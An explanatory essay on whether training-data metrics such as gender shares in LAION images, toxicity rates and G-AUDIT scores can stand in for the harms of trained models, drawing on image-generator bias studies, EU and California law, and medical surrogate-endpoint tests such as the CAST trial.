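# When dataset metrics can stand in for the harms of trained models

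## What a dataset audit measures and how far it lies from harm

A training-data audit inspects the text or images an AI model learns from. The auditor computes dataset metrics, which are numbers that come from the training data alone, such as the share of pictures showing a given group. The auditor then uses these metrics to judge the risk that a model trained on the data would carry. Harm here means damage to people caused by a deployed model's behavior, not a bad score on a test of the model.

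*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) sampled 500 images with "nurse" in the caption from LAION, the public collection of captioned web images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Women appeared in 88.8% of them. An auditor asked to predict how a generator trained on this data will depict nurses might forecast that it will draw women 88.8% of the time, forecast that it will draw them nearly always, or decline to forecast. Even an accurate forecast would not establish whether anyone is worse off as a result.

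### What auditors count

In *SoUnD Framework*, a Google Research scheme for planning audits, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) sort possible analyses by who is in the data, what is in the data, and how the two are associated. They also ask auditors to note whether a number comes straight from the data, like a count of pronouns, or from a classifier's guess, like the perceived gender of someone in a photograph. If it comes from a classifier, the classifier's errors also affect the audit.

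The simplest metric is a group share, the images that show the group divided by all the images counted. For the nurses that is 444/500, or 88.8%. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, the paper behind Amazon's bias-checking tool, express the same fact as class imbalance:

CI = (a − d) / n

Here d is the number of people in the group that may be at a disadvantage, a is the number of people outside it, and n is the total. CI is zero when the two groups are the same size. For the 500 nurses, d is the 56 men, so CI is (444 − 56)/500, or about 0.78.

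Even a simple measure, such as the share of women among images of an occupation, depends on which captions the auditor includes. Among LAION images captioned "engineer", Seshadri and colleagues found about 40% women when the caption also gave the person's gender and about 10% when it did not. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions did so for 68% of the images of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt like "an engineer" is closer to the captions without gender, so the lower figure is probably more relevant, and an auditor who pooled all the captions would miss it.

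When each record has a yes-or-no label, an auditor can compare how often each group receives the favourable one. If a nursing school's records show that it admitted 300 of 400 women and 50 of 100 men, the difference in positive-label rates is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The men may have applied mostly to courses that reject nearly everyone, in which case the gap could shrink or vanish within each course. Hardt and colleagues therefore include a version of the metric that computes a disparity within each subgroup and averages the results, weighted by subgroup size.

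Differences in group shares and in label rates can require different remedies. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. An engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose model underrates female job candidates also collects more records of women, but the model does not improve because its labels are ratings by human assessors and the new records have the same bias. Measuring class imbalance would have helped the first engineer find the fault, but it would have led the second to believe that the extra records had fixed the problem.

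Co-occurrence metrics count how often two things turn up together, such as the word "nurse" and a picture of a woman. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, take all captions containing a given word, keep those whose images show only women or only men, and compute the share with women; across words, these shares predict much of the gender skew in models trained on the same or similar data. For broader themes they use pointwise mutual information, which compares the observed overlap with the overlap that chance would produce:

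PMI(i, t) = log( P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) )

In a made-up dataset of a million images, 400,000 show women, 10,000 have "nurse" in the caption, and 8,880 do both. Women therefore appear in 88.8% of the "nurse" images. Chance alone would give 4,000 overlaps, so the ratio of actual to expected overlaps is 2.22. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.8, where zero would mean no association. PMI and the share can disagree. If women appeared in 88.8% of all images, the PMI for "nurse" would fall to zero while the share stayed at 88.8%. Both measures become unreliable for rare words, and when Girrbach and colleagues compared shares with models, they dropped any word that appeared fewer than 100 times.

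A toxicity rate is the share of documents that a classifier scores above some threshold, so 3,000 flagged pages in 100,000 make a rate of 3%. The rate depends heavily on the threshold. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of how the company cleaned the data for its image generator, reports that OpenAI set its filters for violent and sexual images to miss as little as possible. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, but most of what they removed was harmless, so reading that 5% as the rate of bad content would more than double the true figure.

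The last metric, the duplicate count, is the number of items minus the number of distinct ones once near-copies are grouped together. By OpenAI's measure, almost a quarter of its dataset was surplus near-copies, though some of these differed in ways that matter, such as drawings of one clock at different hours. This metric is unusually closely related to a fault in the model. OpenAI found that an early model sometimes reproduced training pictures outright, and that every picture it reproduced had near-copies in the data. After removing the near-copies and training again, the company repeated its search over 50,000 prompts and found no reproductions.

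### What happens between the data and the model

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a broad corpus, for instance by predicting the next word of a text or recovering a picture from noise. Language models then go through post-training, in which developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant by showing it example answers or by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, for a particular task or behaviour. A language model might learn in pretraining to assume that a nurse is "she" and learn in post-training not to. An auditor who has seen only the pretraining corpus can't tell whether post-training removed the assumption.

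A small change in fine-tuning can shift the gender balance of a model's images a good deal. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned for longer than version 1.4 on a selection of higher-quality images. Seshadri and colleagues found that when the prompt was for a photo of a smiling pilot, version 1.4 generated women 66% of the time and version 1.5 only 35%. For "nurse", they found that both versions generated only women.

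Training also depends on chance. It starts from a random point, called the seed, and two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models. (Image generators start each picture from random noise, and the starting point for that noise is also called a seed. Seshadri and colleagues varied only the picture seeds, so their percentages don't show how much a retrained Stable Diffusion would differ from the released one.) A run's training recipe is the full set of choices behind it, from the data mixture to the model's size, stages and settings. A dataset metric describes only the data part of that recipe.

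### Four links from the count to the harm

The path from a dataset metric to harm to people runs through a measure of the model and then the system's behaviour on a task. A measure of the model is a score from a test under fixed conditions, such as the share of women among pictures generated from a bare prompt. Behaviour on a task is what the system produces when someone uses it for their own purposes, such as illustrating a hospital's recruitment leaflet.

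For nurses, the dataset metric looks sound. The sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the result is close to the share in the US workforce, where 87% of registered nurses are women. The metric relies on a classifier and on images with a single clear face, but when seven human labellers checked 200 of the training and generated images, the classifier agreed with their majority 98% of the time.

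The step to the model holds in direction and fails in size. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women in 100% of its nurse pictures, for all four prompts that Seshadri and colleagues tried. They measure such a change as amplification:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. For nurses, A is 50 − 38.8, or 11.2 points. An auditor could have correctly predicted from the training images that most of the generated nurses would be women, but would have been wrong to expect one in nine to be a man, because none were. The training images were a worse guide for other occupations. Women made up 65.2% of the training images for "supervisor" but between 5% and 18% of the generated ones. For "surgeon", the training share was 30.2%, and the generated share ranged from 16% to 83% depending on the wording of the prompt.

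Measurements of the trained model can also be wrong. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, generated 500 images of nurses with each of six openly downloadable models, labelled them by hand, and found no men. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used an automatic classifier, DeepFace, to label images from one of those six, Stable Diffusion XL, and reported that 40% of its nurses were men. They reported 35% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where Seshadri and colleagues had found none. The classifier is the most likely cause of these gaps, but it may not explain them fully, because the studies used different prompts and, for Stable Diffusion XL, different image resolutions. Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace against human judgment on 50 random images from 20 occupations, a sample that would include two or three nurses. The hand labels deserve more trust, and an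 auditor who tested a good forecast against the DeepFace figures could have rejected it.

Companies add layers between a tested model and the system people use, and dataset metrics can't measure the effects of those layers. In July 2022, OpenAI changed how the DALL·E 2 system handled prompts that describe a person but don't specify race or gender. It didn't change the training data. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. In the successor, DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

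Users also affect the result through how they word their prompts. In FLUX.1-dev, one of the six models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested, the share of men among surgeons was 5% for a "beautiful" portrait and 67% for a "corporate" one, while nurses were female under every wording. An overall average would hide these differences. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias in image generators, found that the same model's output was almost evenly split between men and women across the occupations it studied. Users can also ask for a specific gender, such as a male nurse. When Seshadri and colleagues used captions that stated a gender as prompts, Stable Diffusion matched the gender of the training image 98% of the time.

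When a prompt specifies a nurse's gender, the share of women among nurses in the dataset no longer predicts anything about the picture, though the picture may still carry a stereotype. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked four image generators for a man and a woman in the same job, using the same starting noise for both images in each pair. The men tended to be at work, while the women tended to pose for the camera. A model could learn that pattern even from a dataset with equal numbers of male and female nurses, and counting them would not reveal it.

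The link to harm has the least evidence behind it. Suresh and Guttag, following earlier work by Solon Barocas and colleagues, distinguish allocative harm, in which a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, from representational harm, in which it diminishes an identity. A generator that never draws a male nurse may cause representational harm. Allocative harm requires a further step, such as a man reading the leaflet and not applying, or a hiring tool that learned the same association ranking him lower. Gupta and Brown state that their study involved no human subjects, and Vandewiele and colleagues counted pictures, so neither study can show how often allocative harm occurs.

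There is also no agreed baseline for measuring bias, and a more accurate count of the data would not supply one. Seshadri and colleagues define bias as distance from an even split, so a model that copies the gender balance of the US nursing workforce counts as heavily biased. Measured against labour statistics, which Gupta and Brown also use, the same model would score almost perfectly. Suresh and Guttag discuss image searches for "CEO", a job that women held at 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. They argue that the people affected and other stakeholders should decide whether the results should reflect that figure.

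### Why anyone wants a substitute

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, called the true endpoint, because the surrogate is earlier, cheaper or easier to obtain. For example, a drug trial might record blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. An auditor who infers harm from the nurse count is using a dataset metric as a surrogate for the true endpoint, which is damage to people. Medicine has formal tests for when such a substitution is safe.

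Dataset metrics are attractive for much the same reasons as stand-in measures in medicine. The data exist before the model does, when images can still be added or removed. Counting is also quick. OpenAI needed a few minutes to tally keywords over hundreds of millions of captions, but it had to train two models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered, to see what its filters did. Díaz and colleagues note that the cost of training large models rules out comprehensive studies of which remedies work, so developers have to choose among them with little information about their effects. Harm appears later, and in places nobody listed beforehand, because a general-purpose model may end up in products that its makers never planned. DALL·E 2 went to its first outside users in April 2022, and their reports of biased images partly informed the change in July.

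OpenAI's keyword tally also shows a limit on how early a dataset metric can stand in for a model's harms. The filters had cut the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%, which was consistent with the filtered model's output: asked for "a ceo", it produced images almost entirely of men. But OpenAI knew which words to count because it had already compared images from the filtered and unfiltered models, whereas an auditor with only the dataset would have to guess.

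## The case for auditing the data and the case for testing only the finished system

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, argue in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* that the best opportunity to deal with bias comes before anyone trains or evaluates a model. They use G-AUDIT, a method for auditing medical datasets, to rank a dataset's recorded attributes, from a patient's age to the width of a photograph, by the risk that a model will misuse them. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, take nearly the opposite view for models with many uses. They doubt that a developer can ensure fairness by curating a dataset, and they want more scrutiny of systems as people actually use them.

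### The argument for starting with the data

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on the training data, so the model can learn any pattern that helps predict the right answer, whether or not the developer wanted it to. If a clinic photographs suspected cancers with one camera and everything else with another, a model can do well by recognising the camera. Drenkow and colleagues point to real cases of this behaviour, known as shortcut learning. Models that read X-rays have relied on digital watermarks, and models that look for a collapsed lung have relied on the chest drain used to treat it. These patterns were in the data before anyone trained a model on it, and researchers found them by inspecting images by hand.

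Ordinary testing can miss a shortcut because developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection. The held-back pictures come from the same two cameras, so the model passes the test and then fails at a clinic that owns only one of them. Testing also relies on a dataset, so even someone with no interest in the training data has to audit the test data.

Auditors also argue that checking the data first saves work. A developer who finds the camera problem before training can collect more pictures or drop the affected ones. If the problem turns up after training, the developer has to do that same work, then retrain the model and repeat the tests. An audit of a model also covers only that model, whereas Drenkow and colleagues' G-AUDIT has to run only once for each combination of dataset and task. If the task changes, auditors can reuse much of the computation.

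Some datasets are used to train many models, and their curators can't know which ones or what those models will do. Abeba Birhane and colleagues audited one such dataset, the LAION image collection, for pornography, slurs and hateful stereotypes that anyone training on it would inherit. G-AUDIT, by contrast, needs a label to predict, such as malignant or benign, so an auditor can't run it until someone has decided what the model is for.

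Rare harms give auditors one more reason to look at the data. If a chatbot abuses a user once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss the abuse about 90% of the time, while a search of the training data can cover every document.

### What G-AUDIT measures

G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. Utility is the information that the attribute alone carries about the correct label:

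U = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Y is the label and A is the attribute, such as the camera. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. In a made-up dataset, half the lesions are malignant, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Two cameras took half the pictures each, and 80% of the lesions from one are malignant compared with 20% from the other. Knowing the camera cuts the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the camera's utility is 0.28. (Drenkow and colleagues also adjust their scores for chance and for the number of categories.)

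A camera with high utility does no damage if the pictures don't reveal which camera took them, since the model receives only the pictures. Detectability measures how much the pictures reveal about an attribute such as the camera. The auditors train a separate model to predict the attribute from the picture, apply it to pictures it did not train on, and compute how much information its predictions carry about the true value. Where the disease affects how the picture looks, they train on malignant and benign lesions separately, so that the model can't infer the attribute from the diagnosis.

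Drenkow and colleagues ran the audit on ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions. They left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
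| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions rank as the most likely shortcuts, ahead of the patient characteristics that fairness audits usually check. They probably stand in for the clinic or the type of camera. The separate model could still detect them after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions.

A utility of 0.05 is hard for a doctor to interpret, so the team also estimated the most that a shortcut of that strength could harm a model's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis, and trained a model on each version. They then tested each model on images where the mark behaved as in training and on images where it always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower on the second set. (AUC is the chance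 that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This drop is an approximate upper bound, and probably a loose one, because the mark is easier to see than a real attribute and the association is unlikely to reverse completely in a real clinic.

Drenkow and colleagues describe their results as hypotheses to test on the trained model, so they don't claim that an audit can replace such a test. They also don't treat a high score as proof of a fault. In some datasets, age might score highly because the disease is more common in older people, and then a model is right to use it. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to review the ranking.

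A low score doesn't rule out harm either. Skin colour has a utility of zero in ISIC, so a model gains nothing by using it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. But Raman and colleagues cite studies in which melanoma detectors were more accurate on lighter skin, which they attribute to the large share of lighter-skinned patients in the training data. Counting each group's share of the data could reveal that risk, which the utility score would miss. An auditor who reports that a dataset "passed" has to say which metric it passed and which fault that metric can reveal.

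The same problem appears in the team's audit of medical notes, where the task was to spot stigmatising language about patients. On two of the three versions of the task, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Drenkow and colleagues infer that a model would be more likely to pick up on the specialty than to encode race or sex directly. But in this dataset all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied only on the specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

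There is some evidence that the scores carry over to trained models. Using records from 34,386 intensive-care patients, Drenkow and colleagues compared each attribute's detectability with how easily they could recover it from inside a model trained to predict death. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on which type of model they used to measure detectability. However, a model can encode an attribute without relying on it, and the comparison did not measure whether any patient received worse care.

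### What the law requires

European lawmakers have adopted much of the audit view for the AI systems they class as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the text of the AI Act's data rule as of July 2026, requires providers of these systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must suit the system's intended purpose by being relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and accurate as the provider can make them.

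Because the article refers to purpose, a provider can't satisfy it by auditing a dataset without considering what it will be used for. But the article names no metric and sets no threshold. A provider has to judge which biases are likely to cause harm, but doesn't have to show that the metrics it relies on have ever predicted harm in a trained model.

These duties don't apply yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and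 August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so providers still have no harmonised standard for showing that a dataset is sufficiently representative.

The amending law also partly supports the system view. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council accept that harmful bias can result from what deployers do with a system as well as from how providers build it. They therefore extended to deployers the exception that lets providers process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

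Since 2 August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content, following the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to provide transparency and to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. An outside auditor might learn from a summary which sources to inspect, but the company only has to describe the data and does not have to provide evidence of what that description implies for the model's behaviour.

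California's AB 2013, also a disclosure law, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI released to Californians since the start of 2022. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists the 12 topics that a developer must cover, including the sources of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned them. None of the 12 covers bias, toxicity or harm.

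A lawsuit over AB 2013 has nevertheless raised the question of what people can learn from facts about a dataset. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing among other things that no consumer could usefully evaluate AI models from information about their training data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal found this argument strained credulity and refused the request in March 2026. Bernal also rejected xAI's suggestion that the law was meant to identify datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", a phrase from a labour federation's advocacy documents, and read the law as a source of consumer information.

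On appeal, California has moved closer to the audit view. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports the state's argument that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. The court is considering whether such facts might inform a buyer, which is much easier to show than that they predict harm.

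### The argument for testing the finished system

The makers of a skin-lesion classifier know what it will be used for when they choose the data. Raman and colleagues write about general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whose makers can't list all the uses in advance. They argue that fairness isn't an intrinsic property of these models and emerges only when people deploy and use them. They say the same of safety, citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If they are right, the argument applies even more strongly to datasets, which are one step further from the people affected.

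Speech recognition is one of their examples. These systems make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Such errors would be an annoyance in an app for dictating shopping lists, but in a courtroom they can enter the official transcript and influence the outcome of a case. The training data could be identical in both settings, so no dataset metric would show the difference in harm.

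A model property that is a fault in one use can be a requirement in another. Historians and officials search old property deeds for racially restrictive covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. Raman and colleagues point out that a model "de-biased" to avoid racist language may no longer be able to find these clauses. For that task, an auditor would be wrong to count a low toxicity rate in the training data as a merit.

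The case for testing only the finished system also rests on changes made after pretraining. An audit of the pretraining data does not cover post-training or fine-tuning, and developers can change a system's behaviour later still, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it altered how DALL·E 2 handled prompts about people. Raman and colleagues consider the "bias transfer hypothesis", that bias in a pretrained model passes to models built from it, too unsettled to support direct duties on providers. Fine-tuning experiments provide direct evidence on this hypothesis.

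Developers can produce very different models from the same data by changing other parts of training. The share of women in generated images of pilots was very different for the two versions of Stable Diffusion that Seshadri and colleagues compared, so no single figure from the training data could have matched both.

The last argument for testing only the finished system is that once a model exists, people can run it and see what it does. A test of the whole system measures the combined effects of the data, the training recipe, the filters and the added instructions, including any interactions that nobody has thought of. An auditor working from the data has to predict these effects, so on this view a dataset metric is at best a poor forecast of what a tester can observe.

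I think this is the system view's strongest argument, but it assumes that the test resembles real use. Raman and colleagues classify evaluations by whether they happen before or after deployment, whether they use natural or synthetic data, and whether insiders or outsiders run them, which gives eight types. A benchmark run by the developer before release covers only the tasks its designers thought of. Incident reports from the public come from real use, but they miss harms that people don't notice, such as a group's absence from a system's output. Raman and colleagues recommend a mixture because no single type is enough.

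A failed test also doesn't show what caused the failure. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that when a system discriminates, it is often unclear whether the cause is the original model, a deployer's changes or misuse. Someone then has to trace the cause, and may well end up auditing the training data.

### What Raman and colleagues would ask of companies

Raman and colleagues divide responsibility between providers, who make a general-purpose model available to others, and deployers, who build it into a product or use it internally. A company can be both. Providers would have to disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields, so that investigators could trace a harm to its source and notice when many employers or landlords rely on the same flawed model. Providers would also have to invest in research on which biases persist through pretraining and fine-tuning.

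They still want providers to deal with egregious cases in their data, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. But they don't ask providers to disclose pretraining data or fine-tuning strategies, both because of commercial secrecy and because researchers don't yet have clear methods for interpreting such information. They say future work may show that disclosure is necessary. Their objection to relying on the data is therefore partly provisional, and the research they want providers to fund could overturn it.

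Deployers are closer to the people affected, so they would have more to report: how they use the system, how it personalises its answers, and which social groups its users belong to. Recording social groups is risky, because a record of who is a non-citizen or queer could expose people to surveillance. Raman and colleagues want companies to collect as little of this information as possible and keep it separate from other data. Deployers would also have to run several of the eight types of evaluation.

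The authors don't propose a pass mark, such as a rule that a hiring system must select women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. They think the right standard depends on the setting, and that a regulator can't choose it for uses nobody has thought of. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but a company could make every disclosure, run every evaluation and still release a system that treats people unfairly. The authors concede that transparency alone doesn't guarantee accountability.

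### The factual questions in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about who should bear the work and the expense. The rest turns on questions that evidence can answer:

1. Do dataset statistics track what the trained model does? Auditors expect them to, because training rewards a model for picking up the patterns in its data. Raman and colleagues think that researchers understand the connection too poorly to base rules on it.
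2. Does bias in the data survive later training? If post-training and fine-tuning usually remove it, an audit of the pretraining data describes a problem that few users will ever meet. If they only hide it, the audit is still useful.
3. Does improving the dataset metric reduce the harm? The argument that early repairs are cheap depends on the repairs working.
4. Can harm be forecast from data that look harmless? Auditors count the things they already suspect. If a model can learn harmful behaviour from data that pass all their checks, then a clean audit offers little reassurance.
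5. Do measurements of the model match harm to people? The system view depends on this as much as the audit view does. If they don't match, a test of the finished model is also a stand-in for the outcome that matters, and it can mislead in the same way as a dataset metric.

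## The case for validating each metric first, with tests from medicine

If a test of a finished model can mislead in the same way as a dataset metric, people are relying on a substitute for harm whichever they choose. A third view is that each substitute therefore needs its own evidence. On this view, a dataset metric can stand in for a harm only in a stated setting and for a stated class of changes to the data, and only if someone has shown that it works there. Suppose researchers found that when developers filter web pages, the rate of toxic pages predicts how often a small chatbot insults its users. An auditor could not assume the same for a much larger chatbot or a hiring tool. The finding also would not cover developers who lower the rate by adding clean pages while keeping all the toxic ones.

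Since the 1980s, medical statisticians have developed tests for claims that one measure can stand in for another. No published work appears to apply these tests directly to dataset metrics. The nearest precedent is Schultzberg (October 2026), who used one of them, trial-level surrogacy, for AI evaluations. Applying the tests to datasets therefore relies on an analogy, which fails in one important respect.

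The requirement to state a class of changes comes from *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989). Blood pressure readings may stand in for heart disease in a trial comparing blood pressure drugs. They are unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs, which could prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure. Prentice thought it impractical to look for a surrogate that would work for every treatment.

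Medicine still uses surrogates because waiting for the true endpoint can deprive patients of a good drug. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) describe one success and one failure in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later a trial showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain, but patients did no better and the manufacturer withdrew it. Li and Wei (2026) report in *SurroPilot* that the FDA has withdrawn early approvals based on surrogates for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020.

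### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths too.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Its patients had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats stopped. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and one of the drugs had worked in 1,727 of them, or 75%, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients went on to the main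 trial, which randomly assigned them to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused about two-thirds of the deaths.

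A failure to improve the surrogate cannot explain these deaths, because every patient in the main trial had already shown suppression on a drug in the first phase.

The result was also specific to its drugs and patients. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators kept testing moricizine against placebo after the other two drugs proved dangerous, and changed the entry rules to find patients at higher risk. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the finding to people with other heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied. By the same reasoning, a dataset metric that fails in one setting may still work in another.

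### How a better surrogate can bring more deaths

CAST is the best-known example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes, yet makes outcomes worse. A made-up trial with two equal-sized groups shows how this can happen.

| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with suppressed beats | 40% | 80% |
| Deaths among suppressed patients | 4% | 9% |
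| Deaths among other patients | 8% | 12% |
| Deaths among all patients | 6.4% | 9.6% |

The treatment raises the share of patients with suppressed beats from 40% to 80%, and in both groups these patients die less often than the others. The control group's total death rate is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 8%, or 6.4%. A doctor who knew only the control group's death rates would expect treatment to cut the total to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8%, or 4.8%. But the drug also raises the risk of death for patients whether or not their beats are suppressed, which adds 4.8 points and brings the total to 9.6%.

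In this example, the drug affects survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses such direct effects and two other reasons surrogates fail. A common cause can make the surrogate look more useful than it is. People with healthier hearts may have fewer extra beats and also live longer, so patients whose extra beats are suppressed could live longer even if suppressing the beats were useless or harmful. The surrogate may also be only a sign of an unmeasured process that affects the outcome, and a treatment can change the sign without changing the process.

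Averages can mislead even without any of these faults. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by one point in 90 of 100 patients and lowers it by three points in the other ten. The average rises by 0.6 points, but if survival depends on the surrogate only in those ten, more patients die.

Each cause has a plausible counterpart in training. A developer who deletes toxic pages may also delete most of the text in some dialect, and the model may then serve speakers of that dialect worse. The toxicity rate doesn't measure that loss of text. Carefully edited sources may be both low in toxicity and factually accurate, but filtering other sources for toxicity would not make them accurate.

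### Prentice's condition

Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint. Prentice called S a surrogate for T if a valid test of whether Z affects S is also a valid test of whether Z affects T. The main requirement, in a simplified form for outcomes that either happen or don't, is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate must predict the true outcome. Also, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the estimated risk. In the made-up trial, a suppressed patient has a 4% risk of death on control and a 9% risk on treatment, so the second condition fails.

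Prentice's own example shows how hard the condition is to meet. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" would have to include nearly every cancer that kills. It would also have to be strict enough that, among women with advanced cancer, screened and unscreened women died at the same rate. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

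Checking the condition is also difficult. A researcher adjusts for the surrogate and looks for any remaining effect of treatment, but may miss a real one if the trial is small. The usual procedure also requires the treatment to have a clear effect on both endpoints. *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) covers five case studies, and in four of them the treatment had no statistically significant effect on at least one endpoint.

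A surrogate can satisfy the equation exactly and still differ between treatment groups when the outcome does not. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, made up a trial with 500 patients in each group and a surrogate with three levels. Whatever the treatment, the chance of the outcome is 20% at the lowest level, 50% at the middle one and 80% at the highest. The control group has 50, 300 and 150 patients at the three levels, and the treated group has 150, 100 and 250. Despite these different distributions, 280 patients in each group have the outcome. Prentice knew this could happen but excluded exact cancellation by assumption because he thought it would rarely matter.

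### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases*, replaced the pass-or-fail condition with an estimate of how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

PE = (β − β_S) / β

β is the effect of the treatment on the true endpoint, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If nothing remains, the proportion explained (PE) is 1. If adjusting for the surrogate makes no difference, it is 0.

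Freedman and colleagues applied the formula to a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Of the men on the drug, 6.9% had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% of those on placebo. Adjusting for cholesterol changed the drug's estimated effect on the log-odds scale from −0.261 to −0.131. The estimated share of the benefit explained by cholesterol was therefore half, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which they concluded was too wide to be useful.

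More data would help, but few trials have enough. Suppose a surrogate explains all of a treatment's effect, and the effect is twice its standard error, about the minimum for statistical significance. Freedman and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would then have a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. If the effect were four times its standard error, the chance would be 92%.

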